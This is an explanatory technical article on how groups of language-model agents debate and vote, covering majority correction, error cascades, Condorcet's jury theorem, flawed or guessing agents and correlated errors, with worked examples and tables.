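# Majority correction and error cascades when language models debate and vote

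## How groups of language models debate and vote

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then settle on a single answer for the group, usually by majority vote. Language models generate text partly at random, so even identical copies often give different answers, and developers run several in the hope that the others will catch a mistake that one of them makes. In majority correction, a correct majority outvotes the agents that start wrong, or those agents switch to its answer. But an agent that had the right answer may also drop it because its peers gave a different one. In an error cascade, a wrong answer spreads from agent to agent until the group settles on it, even when only one or two agents started with it.

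### One question, two endings

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) includes a typical question among its prompts. A man is choosing between two venues for a party. The first charges a flat $200, and food would cost him another $5 per guest. The second charges $25 per guest, including food. At how many guests do the two cost the same? With x guests, 200 + 5x = 25x, so the answer is 10. The obvious mistake is to forget the food at the first venue, which gives 200 = 25x and an answer of 8.

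Suppose five agents, A to E, get this question. (The two runs here are invented to illustrate the process.) Each agent first answers alone and writes out its reasoning. A, B and C answer 10, while D and E leave out the food and answer 8. If the group voted now, 10 would win three to two.

Each agent receives the other four responses, including their reasoning, and answers again. In the first run, D compares its equation with A's, finds the missing 5x and changes its answer to 10. E keeps its answer for a round and then also changes to 10. The second run starts from the same private answers, but E's response now includes a plausible argument that the cost of food drops out of the comparison because guests eat at either venue. B accepts this and changes to 8. A and C then each see three responses for 8 and one for 10, and both switch to 8.

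| Stage | A | B | C | D | E | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers, both runs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10, by 3 to 2 |
| First run, round 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10, by 4 to 1 |
| First run, round 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10, unanimous |
| Second run, round 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8, by 3 to 2 |
| Second run, round 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8, unanimous |

An observer without the answer key could not tell the two endings apart, because in both, all five agents give the same answer and each gives reasons for it. In the second run, the group would have done better to vote without discussion.

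This raises three questions. The first is what corrects errors, in particular how much counting votes contributes and how much exchanging reasons adds. The second is what spreads errors. B changed its answer because of an argument, whereas A and C may have changed theirs only because of the number of agents on the other side. The third is whether groups shift abruptly from correcting errors to spreading them. As the share of flawed or initially wrong agents rises, a group's accuracy might fall gradually, or it might hold up until the share reaches some threshold and then drop. A threshold seems plausible because B's switch alone changed the majority and the rest followed, but an invented example cannot establish that real groups behave this way.

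### The usual protocol and its origin

Most experiments build on a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers privately, then reads all the other responses and revises its own. The agents repeat the reading and revision for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues drew on Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", the idea that intelligence arises from many simpler processes interacting. Their agents were mostly copies of one model, though they also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard.

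In the procedure Wynn and colleagues describe, each agent first receives the question and returns an answer with reasons. In every later round, it receives the question again, its own previous response and the other agents' responses, with a request to use their reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. When the responses are too long for the model's input, an extra call to the model summarises them first. After the last round, a program extracts the final answer from each response and counts the answers.

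That prompt doesn't tell agents to defend a side or to win, so "debate" is a slightly misleading word for what they do. The word also has an older use in AI safety. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that models argue in front of a judge, so that the judge can catch contradictions that would be hard to find unaided. The procedure of Du and colleagues has no judge, and the agents that argue also vote, so some researchers prefer to call it deliberation.

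Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a compact formal version. Take N agents and a question x, and let yᵢ(t) be the answer of agent i after round t. The private answers are yᵢ(0). In each later round,

yᵢ(t) = D(x; Rᵢ(t)),

where Rᵢ(t) is the set of previous-round answers that agent i can see and D is one round of revision. After T rounds a voting function V returns the most frequent of the answers y₁(T), …, y_N(T). With T = 0 the discussion disappears and a plain vote over the private answers remains. A vote and a debate are therefore the same procedure stopped at different times, and an experimenter can score both on the same set of private answers.

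Many variants differ in the set Rᵢ(t). In the decentralised form, every agent sees every answer. In a sparse form, each agent sees only a few neighbours' answers, which saves computation. In a centralised form, one agent collects the responses and writes the updated answer. Variants also differ in timing. Choi and colleagues have all agents revise at once, but in some other set-ups the agents speak in turn, so the second speaker has already read what the first wrote in that round.

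### Self-consistency, or voting without discussion

Voting without debate is a slightly older method than debate between language models. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompt a single model to reason step by step, sample many complete solutions to the same question (40 in their main experiments), and return the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They describe the method as a "self-ensemble" because all the solutions come from one model. Each solution is generated independently of the others.

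The method relies on a hypothesis by Wang and colleagues that wrong solutions are less likely than correct ones to agree on an answer. The party problem can be solved correctly in several ways, all of which give 10, while mistakes can lead to many different numbers. One sample might divide 200 by 5 and get 40, and another might subtract incorrectly. If the errors scatter like this, the right answer can win with well under half of the samples, because "majority vote" strictly means a plurality when there are more than two possible answers. If most of the samples make the same mistake and leave out the food, 8 wins, and drawing more samples only makes that outcome more certain. The samples are generated independently, so they can neither correct one another's mistakes nor spread them.

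Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. For essays or free-text diagnoses, someone has to supply a test for whether two answers agree.

Comparing a debate with a vote doesn't isolate the effect of reading other agents' answers, because debating agents also get extra attempts at the question and might have found their own mistakes on a second look. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) therefore computes three group decisions for every question: the majority of the private answers, the majority after debate, and the majority after an equal number of rounds in which each agent reconsiders alone. It also tracks wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all the agents finish with the same wrong answer, as they do at the end of a completed error cascade. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases from narrower wrong majorities, since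 a group scores zero whether it is wrong by three votes to two or by five to nil.

### Who decides, and who is in the group

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two families of decision rule for groups, voting and consensus. Under a voting rule, the agents keep several candidate answers during the discussion and choose among them at the end. In the simplest version, each agent has one vote, and a tie sends the group back for another round. Under a consensus rule, the agents work on one shared answer and state in each turn whether they agree with the previous message. The discussion stops once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agree, depending on the rule.

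A group can reach a "consensus" without counting answers. In Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents speak in a fixed order, and the consensus is whatever answer the last speaker holds at the final turn. If the five agents finish with 10, 10, 10, 8 and 8, and E speaks last and holds 8, a vote returns 10 but this kind of consensus returns 8. The last speaker has read the whole exchange and may weigh it better than a count would, but the group's answer is wrong whenever that agent's answer is wrong.

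Ties also need a rule, and the choice matters in groups of three to five agents with several options. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, break ties alphabetically by option letter. Becker and colleagues let a tied group continue and mark it wrong if it is still tied after the fifth turn.

Experimenters also choose whether to build a group from one model or several. In a single-model group, the agents differ only through random sampling and their prompts, which may include expert personas like those Kaesberg and colleagues assign. Choi and colleagues prefer such groups for their main comparison because any change after the private answers must then come from communication, not from a difference in ability. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Different models may make different mistakes, but they may also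 be so unequal in ability that a strong agent has to read the work of a weak one.

### Four outcomes

Comparing a group's final answer with its initial majority shows what the debate changed. The initial majority is the answer that most agents hold before any of them has read another's response. Both answers can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The names in the table come from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues use the same four outcomes but call them preserved, collapse, correction and unrepaired.

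| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | Preserved | Corrupted |
| Initial majority wrong | Recovered | Failed recovery |

The first run of the party question is a case of preservation because the majority was already right, three to two, even though D and E each corrected a mistake. The second run is a case of corruption. If three agents had started with 8 and the group had still finished with 10, that would have been recovery. A count of private answers can never produce recovery, because agents have to move against the majority, either when a correct minority persuades them or when they find the mistake themselves. An error cascade can occur in either cell of the right-hand column, since a wrong answer may spread from a minority to the whole group or from a bare majority to the last holdouts.

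Corruption and recovery cancel out in an accuracy score. As Li and colleagues point out, final accuracy minus initial accuracy equals the number of recovered questions minus the number of corrupted ones, divided by the total number of questions. If a debate recovers ten questions in a hundred and corrupts nine, accuracy rises by one percentage point, although the group changed its answer on nineteen.

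A debate raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones. Let p be the share of questions on which the initial majority is right, c the share of those right majorities that the debate makes wrong, and r the share of wrong majorities that it corrects. The change in accuracy is (1 − p)r − pc, which is positive only if r/c is greater than p/(1 − p). This threshold rises with p. When the initial majority is right on 50% of questions, r only has to exceed c, but at 80% it has to be more than four times c.

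### Agents that guess, are misinformed or lean

Agents can be unreliable in different ways, which affect a group differently. A guessing agent has no useful information, so it is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. A misinformed agent has read something false that points to a particular wrong answer. If one agent in the party example had a note claiming that the first venue now includes food, it would reason correctly from the note and answer 8, and so would every other agent with the same note. A biased agent leans towards one option, such as the first in a list, whatever the evidence. It does well on questions where that option is correct and badly on the rest, so its average accuracy is a poor predictor of its effect on the vote on any one question.

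Becker and colleagues call their groups benign because they contain no adversaries. Every agent follows the protocol and none tries to deceive, and the falsehood enters only through a background passage that some agents receive. A weaker agent, by contrast, runs on a less capable model. It may score well above chance and still be the worst member of its group.

Two bodies of research use the word "uninformed" in opposite senses. Jury theory, the mathematics of when majorities get things right, goes back to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. An uninformed voter in that tradition knows nothing. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023), for example, gives uninformed voters a probability of exactly 0.5 of being right on a two-way choice, and contrasts them with experts, who do better, and partisans,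 who always vote for their side. Becker and colleagues use "uninformed" for an agent that received no extra passage. This agent has the model's normal knowledge and lacks only the falsehood, so it is usually the more accurate member of the group. Adding uninformed members therefore adds noise in jury theory but better judgement in Becker and colleagues' groups. Calling the first kind a "guessing agent" and the second an "unexposed agent" avoids the confusion.

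## What a vote can correct when some agents guess or lean the wrong way

A plain vote over private answers corrects errors only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. This depends on how often each agent is right and on whether the agents err independently, meaning that one agent's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. Groups of language models often don't err independently, and the next section covers the consequences. Assuming independence gives a baseline that can be calculated exactly.

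### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, it has two assumptions: the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability p of being right, with p greater than 1/2. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters N and approaches 1 as N grows without limit. For any particular N it is

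P(N) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(N, k) counts the ways of choosing them. With p = 0.8, one voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three 89.6% and a majority of five 94.2%.

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why larger groups do better. The newcomers can change the result only if the majority leads by one vote and both vote against it. This corrects the result if both newcomers are right and introduces an error if both are wrong. When all voters have accuracy p, the ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p, or four to one at p = 0.8.

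If each voter is right less than half the time, each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.753 for 11 voters, 0.926 for 51 and 0.979 for 101. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is wrong with these same probabilities. If each voter is right exactly half the time, a majority vote is no better than a coin toss, whatever the size of the group.

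When each voter's chance of being right, p, is only slightly above 1/2, adding voters improves the majority slowly. In List and Goodin's calculation, a majority of 1,001 voters with p = 0.51 is right only 73.7% of the time. Aksu (2026), *Odds Law*, gives a bound for p above 1/2, under which the majority of N votes is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²). Halving the distance between p and 1/2 therefore quadruples the number of votes that the bound requires for the same reliability. Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this case, in which language-model agents are independent and each is right more than half the time.

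The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. If voters are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that leads by m votes is right with probability pᵐ/(pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ), whatever the size of the group. At p = 0.8, a five-to-nil vote is right 99.9% of the time and a four-to-one vote 98.5%, but a three-to-two vote only 80%, which is no better than asking one agent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a larger example. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before the votes are seen, but only 84.5% if the split is eight to six. Some dissent is normal even in very accurate groups. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet each side gets at least two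 votes in 61% of cases.

### How many flawed agents a vote can absorb

Now let a share f of the agents be flawed and right with probability g, while the rest are right with probability p. There are still two options, p is above 1/2, and g is below it. The expected share of correct votes is fg + (1 − f)p, which is also the average accuracy of the group. In a very large group the actual share settles at this value, so the majority is right if

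fg + (1 − f)p > 1/2.

Rewriting the left-hand side as p − f(p − g) and solving for f gives

f < f* = (p − 1/2)/(p − g).

As the group grows, the probability that the vote is right approaches 1 if the share of flawed agents stays below f*, and 0 if it stays above f*.

With p = 0.8 and flawed agents that are always wrong (g = 0), f* is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The vote fails well before the flawed agents become a majority because the sound agents' mistakes add to the wrong votes. If the flawed agents are right 20% of the time, f* rises to 50%, and if they are right 40% of the time, it rises to 75%. When the flawed agents are always wrong, f* drops to about 17% at p = 0.6 and can't exceed 50% even if the sound agents are nearly perfect.

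In one special case, an agent works out its answer as well as the others and then votes for the opposite. Here g = 1 − p, so f* is 1/2 whatever the value of p. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) reports a similar result for computers that jointly train a model and vote on the direction of each adjustment, where training still converges if fewer than half of them invert their votes. An agent that is always wrong does more damage than one that inverts its vote, because the inverted vote is correct whenever the agent's private answer was a mistake. A misinformed agent that fully accepts its false material is almost always wrong on that question. A later section covers experiments on how often real agents accept such material.

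For pure guessers, by contrast, g = 1/2 and the formula gives f* = 1, so a large vote still favors the truth unless every agent is guessing. The guessers' votes split evenly on average, so the sound agents keep their lead, though it is a smaller share of the total. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, describes the extreme version, sometimes called the miracle of aggregation. A small share of the voters know the answer and everyone else tosses a coin, yet the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If 10% know the answer, the expected correct share is 55%, and it takes about 240 voters for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

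### Five agents, one replacement at a time

Most experiments on debate use far smaller groups. The table starts with five agents, each right 80% of the time, and replaces them one by one with three kinds of flawed agent. The biased agents in the middle column always choose option A, which is correct on half of the questions.

| Agents replaced | Replacements always wrong | Replacements always choose A | Replacements guess |
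|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.752 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.613 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If two of the five agents are always wrong, the vote is right only when the other three are all right, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512. A third always-wrong agent guarantees a wrong majority. Replacing sound agents with guessers lowers accuracy gradually, and the group still does better than chance as long as one sound agent remains.

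The biased agents and the guessers both average 50% accuracy, but from the second replacement onwards the biased agents do more harm, because they always vote together, while two guessers often cancel each other out. On questions where A is wrong, both biased agents are always wrong, and the vote is right 51.2% of the time. They raise the vote's accuracy to 99.2% on questions where A is right, but this is a small gain over the 94.2% that five sound agents would reach.

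The guessers also do harm that the large-group formula misses. Three sound agents without any guessers are right 89.6% of the time, and adding two guessers lowers this to 82.4%. The argument about pairs of newcomers shows how good an addition has to be. If the existing agents all have accuracy p and two newcomers have accuracy r, the newcomers raise the group's accuracy only if

r/(1 − r) > √(p/(1 − p)).

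At p = 0.8 the right-hand side is 2, so each newcomer has to be right more than two thirds of the time. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time would make the vote worse, even though they are better than chance. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier work by Karotkin and Paroush on this trade-off, in which adding much weaker members lowers the average ability enough to outweigh the benefit of a larger group, and accuracy at first falls as the group grows.

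Average accuracy determines whether the vote is right in a very large group, but in a small one it also matters how that accuracy is distributed. Four agents at 0.8 and one that is always wrong have an average of 0.64, and their vote is right 81.9% of the time, compared with 74.9% for five identical agents at 0.64. *More, better or different?* (2024) explains that a mixed jury can beat a uniform one with the same average only if it contains several members who are better than the average and whose influence outweighs that of the weak ones. This advantage disappears once the weak members can outvote the rest. Two agents at 0.8 and three that are always wrong average 0.32, and their vote is never right, whereas five identical agents at 0.32 would be right about 19% of the time.

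Much of this loss comes from counting every vote equally. If someone knows how accurate each voter is, the best rule for two options gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A guesser has a weight of zero, and a voter below 1/2 has a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other option. In an example from Romaniega Sancho, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the experts gives the right answer 90% of the time, a plain majority of all five 87.7%, and a suitably weighted vote 92.7%, because the weaker voters decide the outcome only when the two experts disagree. In a plain vote among language models, this information about accuracy isn't available, and the right weights may change from one question to the next.

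### Why the threshold is sharp only in large groups

Two always-wrong agents out of five make up 40% of the group, above the 37.5% threshold, but the vote is still right slightly more than half the time. With 40 always-wrong agents out of 101, the vote is right about 30% of the time, and with 400 out of 1,001, about 2% of the time. The expected share of correct votes is about 48% in all three groups, but the actual share is less likely to rise above 50% by chance in a larger group.

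For independent votes, the standard deviation of the correct share is s/√N, where s² = fg(1 − g) + (1 − f)p(1 − p). With p = 0.8 and always-wrong agents at the threshold share, s is about 0.32. Raising f by one percentage point lowers the expected correct share by p − g, here 0.8 of a point. Putting the two together, the vote's accuracy falls from about 84% to about 16% as f crosses a band around f* with a width of roughly

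2s/((p − g)√N) ≈ 0.79/√N.

This band is about 8 percentage points wide for 101 agents and 2.5 points wide for 1,001. Quadrupling the number of agents halves the width. In an infinitely large group the band has no width, and accuracy drops from 1 to 0 at f*. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition, and the smoothed version in a finite group a crossover. For five agents the formula gives a width of 35 points, although a normal approximation is crude at that size. Replacing one agent moves f by 20 points, so an experiment with five agents can measure accuracy at only two or three values of f near the threshold and can't show whether the change would be abrupt in a larger group.

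Even without any discussion, voting produces a steep fall in accuracy as the number of flawed agents rises. Such a fall is therefore not enough to show that errors spread from agent to agent. Showing that requires comparing the debate with a vote over the same private answers.

### How scattered wrong answers protect a correct plurality

Self-consistency relies on wrong answers scattering, so that the right one can win with fewer than half of the votes. List and Goodin prove that, for any number of options, if every voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With k options and errors spread evenly, any accuracy above 1/k is enough. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example for open-ended questions, in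 which an answer that appears in only 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% all differ from one another.

The condition compares the correct option with the most popular wrong one, so the distribution of errors matters as much as their number. In the table, independent agents answer a question with four options, and each is right 40% of the time. Only their choice of wrong answers varies. Ties are broken at random.

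| Right answer | Three wrong answers | Vote of five agents is right | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.509 | right |
| 40% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.490 | right |
| 40% | 45%, 15%, 0% | 0.415 | wrong |
| 40% | 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.317 | wrong |

The agents are equally accurate in the top and bottom rows, but the vote does better than a single agent in the top row and worse in the bottom row. When all the errors fall on one option, the question is in effect a choice between two answers, so Condorcet's reversal applies. The last column follows from a result for independent voters in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025). As the number of voters grows, the probability that the correct option wins goes to 1 if it is the option a voter is most likely to choose, and to 0 if some wrong option is more likely.

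Even when voters are more likely to choose the correct option than any other, it needs many voters to win reliably if its lead is narrow. In List and Goodin's calculations, which count ties as failures, the correct option wins under the pattern in the second row with probability 0.770 for 51 voters and 0.980 for 301. If each voter chooses among the four options with probabilities of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, the correct one, at 26%, wins with probability only 0.476 even with 1,001 voters.

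Flawed agents also do less damage when they disagree with one another. Suppose the sound agents are right 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options. If the flawed agents are always wrong but also scatter, a large vote still picks the right answer until they make up 68.75% of the group. If they all choose the same wrong option, the limit drops to 42.3%. This second case applies to agents who share one false note. There is no such threshold for agents who guess at random among the four options, even though they are right just 25% of the time, because they add equally to all four totals. (The earlier formula for f* is for two options and doesn't apply here.) *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) notes that the number of correct answers in a sample determines whether the right answer has a strict majority, but not whether it wins a plurality.

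Language models often repeat the same wrong answer instead of spreading their errors across the options. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, repeatedly sampled GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. A simulation that made every question equally hard and spread the wrong votes evenly predicted that the most common answer would be wrong at most 0.6% of the time in three of their four data sets, and 8.8% in the fourth. It was actually wrong between 42% and 60% of the time. Some of that gap arises because certain questions are much harder than others, so they also ran simulations that kept each question at its own difficulty. Across their GPT-4.1 data, spreading the wrong votes evenly then reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement among samples in cases where the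 vote was wrong. When the simulated votes also favoured the wrong options that the model had favoured in other runs of the same question, the figure for GPQA Diamond rose to between 81% and 93%. For five open-weights models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, it was close to 100%. These results show that a stable preference for particular wrong options, followed by independent sampling, is enough to produce most of the wrong agreement on these questions, though they don't explain why a model prefers those options.

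The reversal then happens one question at a time, because the theorem's p is a model's chance of being right on a single question, not its average score on a benchmark. A model may give the right answer to one question in 90% of its samples and to another in 10%, and a vote pushes the first figure towards 100% and the second towards zero. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, drawing about 64 samples per question. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when most questions get worse because a question that the model gets right in 10% of its samples can lose at most ten percentage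 points, while one where the right answer leads with 40% can gain up to sixty.

A large margin didn't reliably identify the questions on which the vote was right, either. Where agreement among the samples was highest, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Under Condorcet's assumptions, an error would have been very unlikely when many voters nearly all agreed. Bahuguna found no mechanism that explains the failure. The figures come from two small models on unusually hard questions, so stronger models may well do better. But a vote's margin can be used to calculate the probability that the vote is right only if the agents are right more often than wrong on the question at hand, and there is no way to tell from the margin whether they are.

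## What correlated errors do to a vote

Agents can make the same mistakes without reading one another's answers. They may have been trained on the same data, or the same questions may be hard for all of them. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much their mistakes coincide, from 0 when they err independently to 1 when they are always wrong on the same questions. Discussion can increase this correlation, but this section covers only agents that vote without discussion.

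### Effective group size

Let each of N agents be right with probability p, and score 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the share of correct votes is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

Var = p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

For n independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective group size,

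n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which tends to 1/ρ as N grows. The formula comes from survey sampling, where statisticians use it for respondents who resemble one another. The table applies it to agents with ρ = 0.1 that are each right 80% of the time.

| Agents | Effective group size | Standard deviation of the correct share | Same, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 21.2 points | 17.9 points |
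| 100 | 9.2 | 13.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 12.7 points | 1.3 points |

Increasing a group of this kind from 100 agents to 1,000 adds less than one effective agent, and the effective number can never exceed ten.

### Shared causes that push accuracy below one half

Effective group size measures how widely the share of correct votes varies, but a two-way vote fails only when that share drops below one half. Groups with the same average accuracy p and error correlation ρ can differ in how often this happens. Suppose the agents are independent once a shared cause, such as the difficulty of the question, is fixed. In the first group, each agent is right 88% of the time on five questions in seven and 60% of the time on the other two. In the second, each agent is right 84% of the time on ten questions in eleven and 40% of the time on the eleventh. Both groups have an average accuracy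 of 80% and an error correlation of 0.1. With enough agents, however, the majority in the first group is right on every question, while the majority in the second is wrong on one question in eleven (9%). Nine independent agents with 80% accuracy would produce a wrong majority 2% of the time, so the effective group size predicts neither result.

Aksu proves the general version. Let p(S) be each agent's accuracy once the shared cause S is fixed. The errors that remain are independent, so in a very large group the share of correct votes settles at p(S), and the majority is wrong whenever p(S) is below one half. Leaving aside the case where p(S) is exactly one half, the probability of a wrong majority therefore tends to

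P[p(S) < 1/2].

Correlation only slows the vote's improvement unless a shared cause pushes accuracy that low. In the cases where one does, adding agents can't correct the vote.

Turning a measured correlation into an error limit requires an assumption about how the shared cause varies. Two papers assume a bell curve: Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, and Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. In their model, each agent has a hidden score, made up of a part that all the agents share and a part of its own, and the agent errs when the score passes a cutoff. If λ is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two agents, the error of a very large majority tends to

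Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√λ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 the limit is 11.7%, compared with 20% for one agent. (λ is larger than ρ for the same agents, so the two aren't interchangeable.) Turkmen and colleagues prove that when all agents have the same accuracy and the same λ, even the best possible rule for combining their answers can't get below this limit. The limit is positive for every λ above zero because a bell curve has no bounds, so the shared part is occasionally extreme enough to mislead almost everyone. Real shared causes may be milder than that, as in the group whose accuracy never falls below 60%.

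### Repeated samples from one model

When all the votes are samples from one model, the shared cause is the question itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, write pₖ for the model's chance of answering question k correctly and p̄ for its average over all questions. The error correlation between two samples is then

ρ = Var(pₖ)/(p̄(1 − p̄)).

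So ρ can be high even though the samples are generated independently, because some questions are much harder for the model than others. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions where the model's most common answer is right.

Suppose that 80% of the questions in a two-option test are easy, and the model gets each of them right in 90% of its samples. The other 20% are misleading, and it gets each of those right in only 30%. Average accuracy is 78%, and ρ is about 0.34.

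| Samples | Easy questions | Misleading questions | All questions | Independent agents at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 | 0.926 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 0.803 | 0.999 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |

The vote soon corrects nearly every mistake on the easy questions. After that, extra samples only remove the correct results that came by chance on the misleading questions. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it would be with independent errors. When five independent agents with 78% accuracy all agree, they are right 99.8% of the time, but five agreeing samples from this model are right only 93.4% of the time, because most unanimous errors come from the misleading questions.

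Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the prediction on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in groups of up to 30, using five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They estimated the distribution of each model's answers to each question and used it to calculate how accurate a vote should be. The calculated and observed accuracies differed by 0.48 percentage points on average. Error correlation averaged 0.78, and voting over unlimited samples would have improved on a single sample by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on each benchmark. For two-way outcomes, they prove that voting can't change accuracy by more than 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ), which is 7 points when mean accuracy p̄ is 0.8 and error correlation ρ is 0.78. When ρ is high, the model is nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on the others, so voting has little effect on accuracy.

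The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably made the samples more alike. Two of the models reasoned first anyway. Their average correlation was lower (0.66, against 0.81 for the rest), and their votes improved by 7.2 and 2.8 points between one sample and thirty. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B also lowered the correlation, but the vote was no more accurate because the extra variety went into wrong answers.

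### Correlated errors across different models

Using different models would help if they failed on different questions, or at least chose different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. On Helm, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

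Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by about 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with how far agreement exceeded chance, so a shared company or architecture doesn't explain most of the agreement on errors. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but this finding suggests that a vote among them is less likely to correct the mistakes that remain.

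More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

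The 15 models tested by Manrique and colleagues averaged 74.6%. The majority vote beat that average by almost ten points and beat 11 of the models individually, though the researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote lost to the best model partly because errors coincided and partly because every model had an equal vote, including two that scored below 60%. The researchers also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but can't recover it by voting. However, if 15 agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of how much knowledge the vote wasted.

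The same paper finds that models cluster by ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its measure counts all matching answers, including correct ones. Two models that are both right on nearly 90% of the questions will therefore match on most of them, even if their errors differ. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at shared errors.

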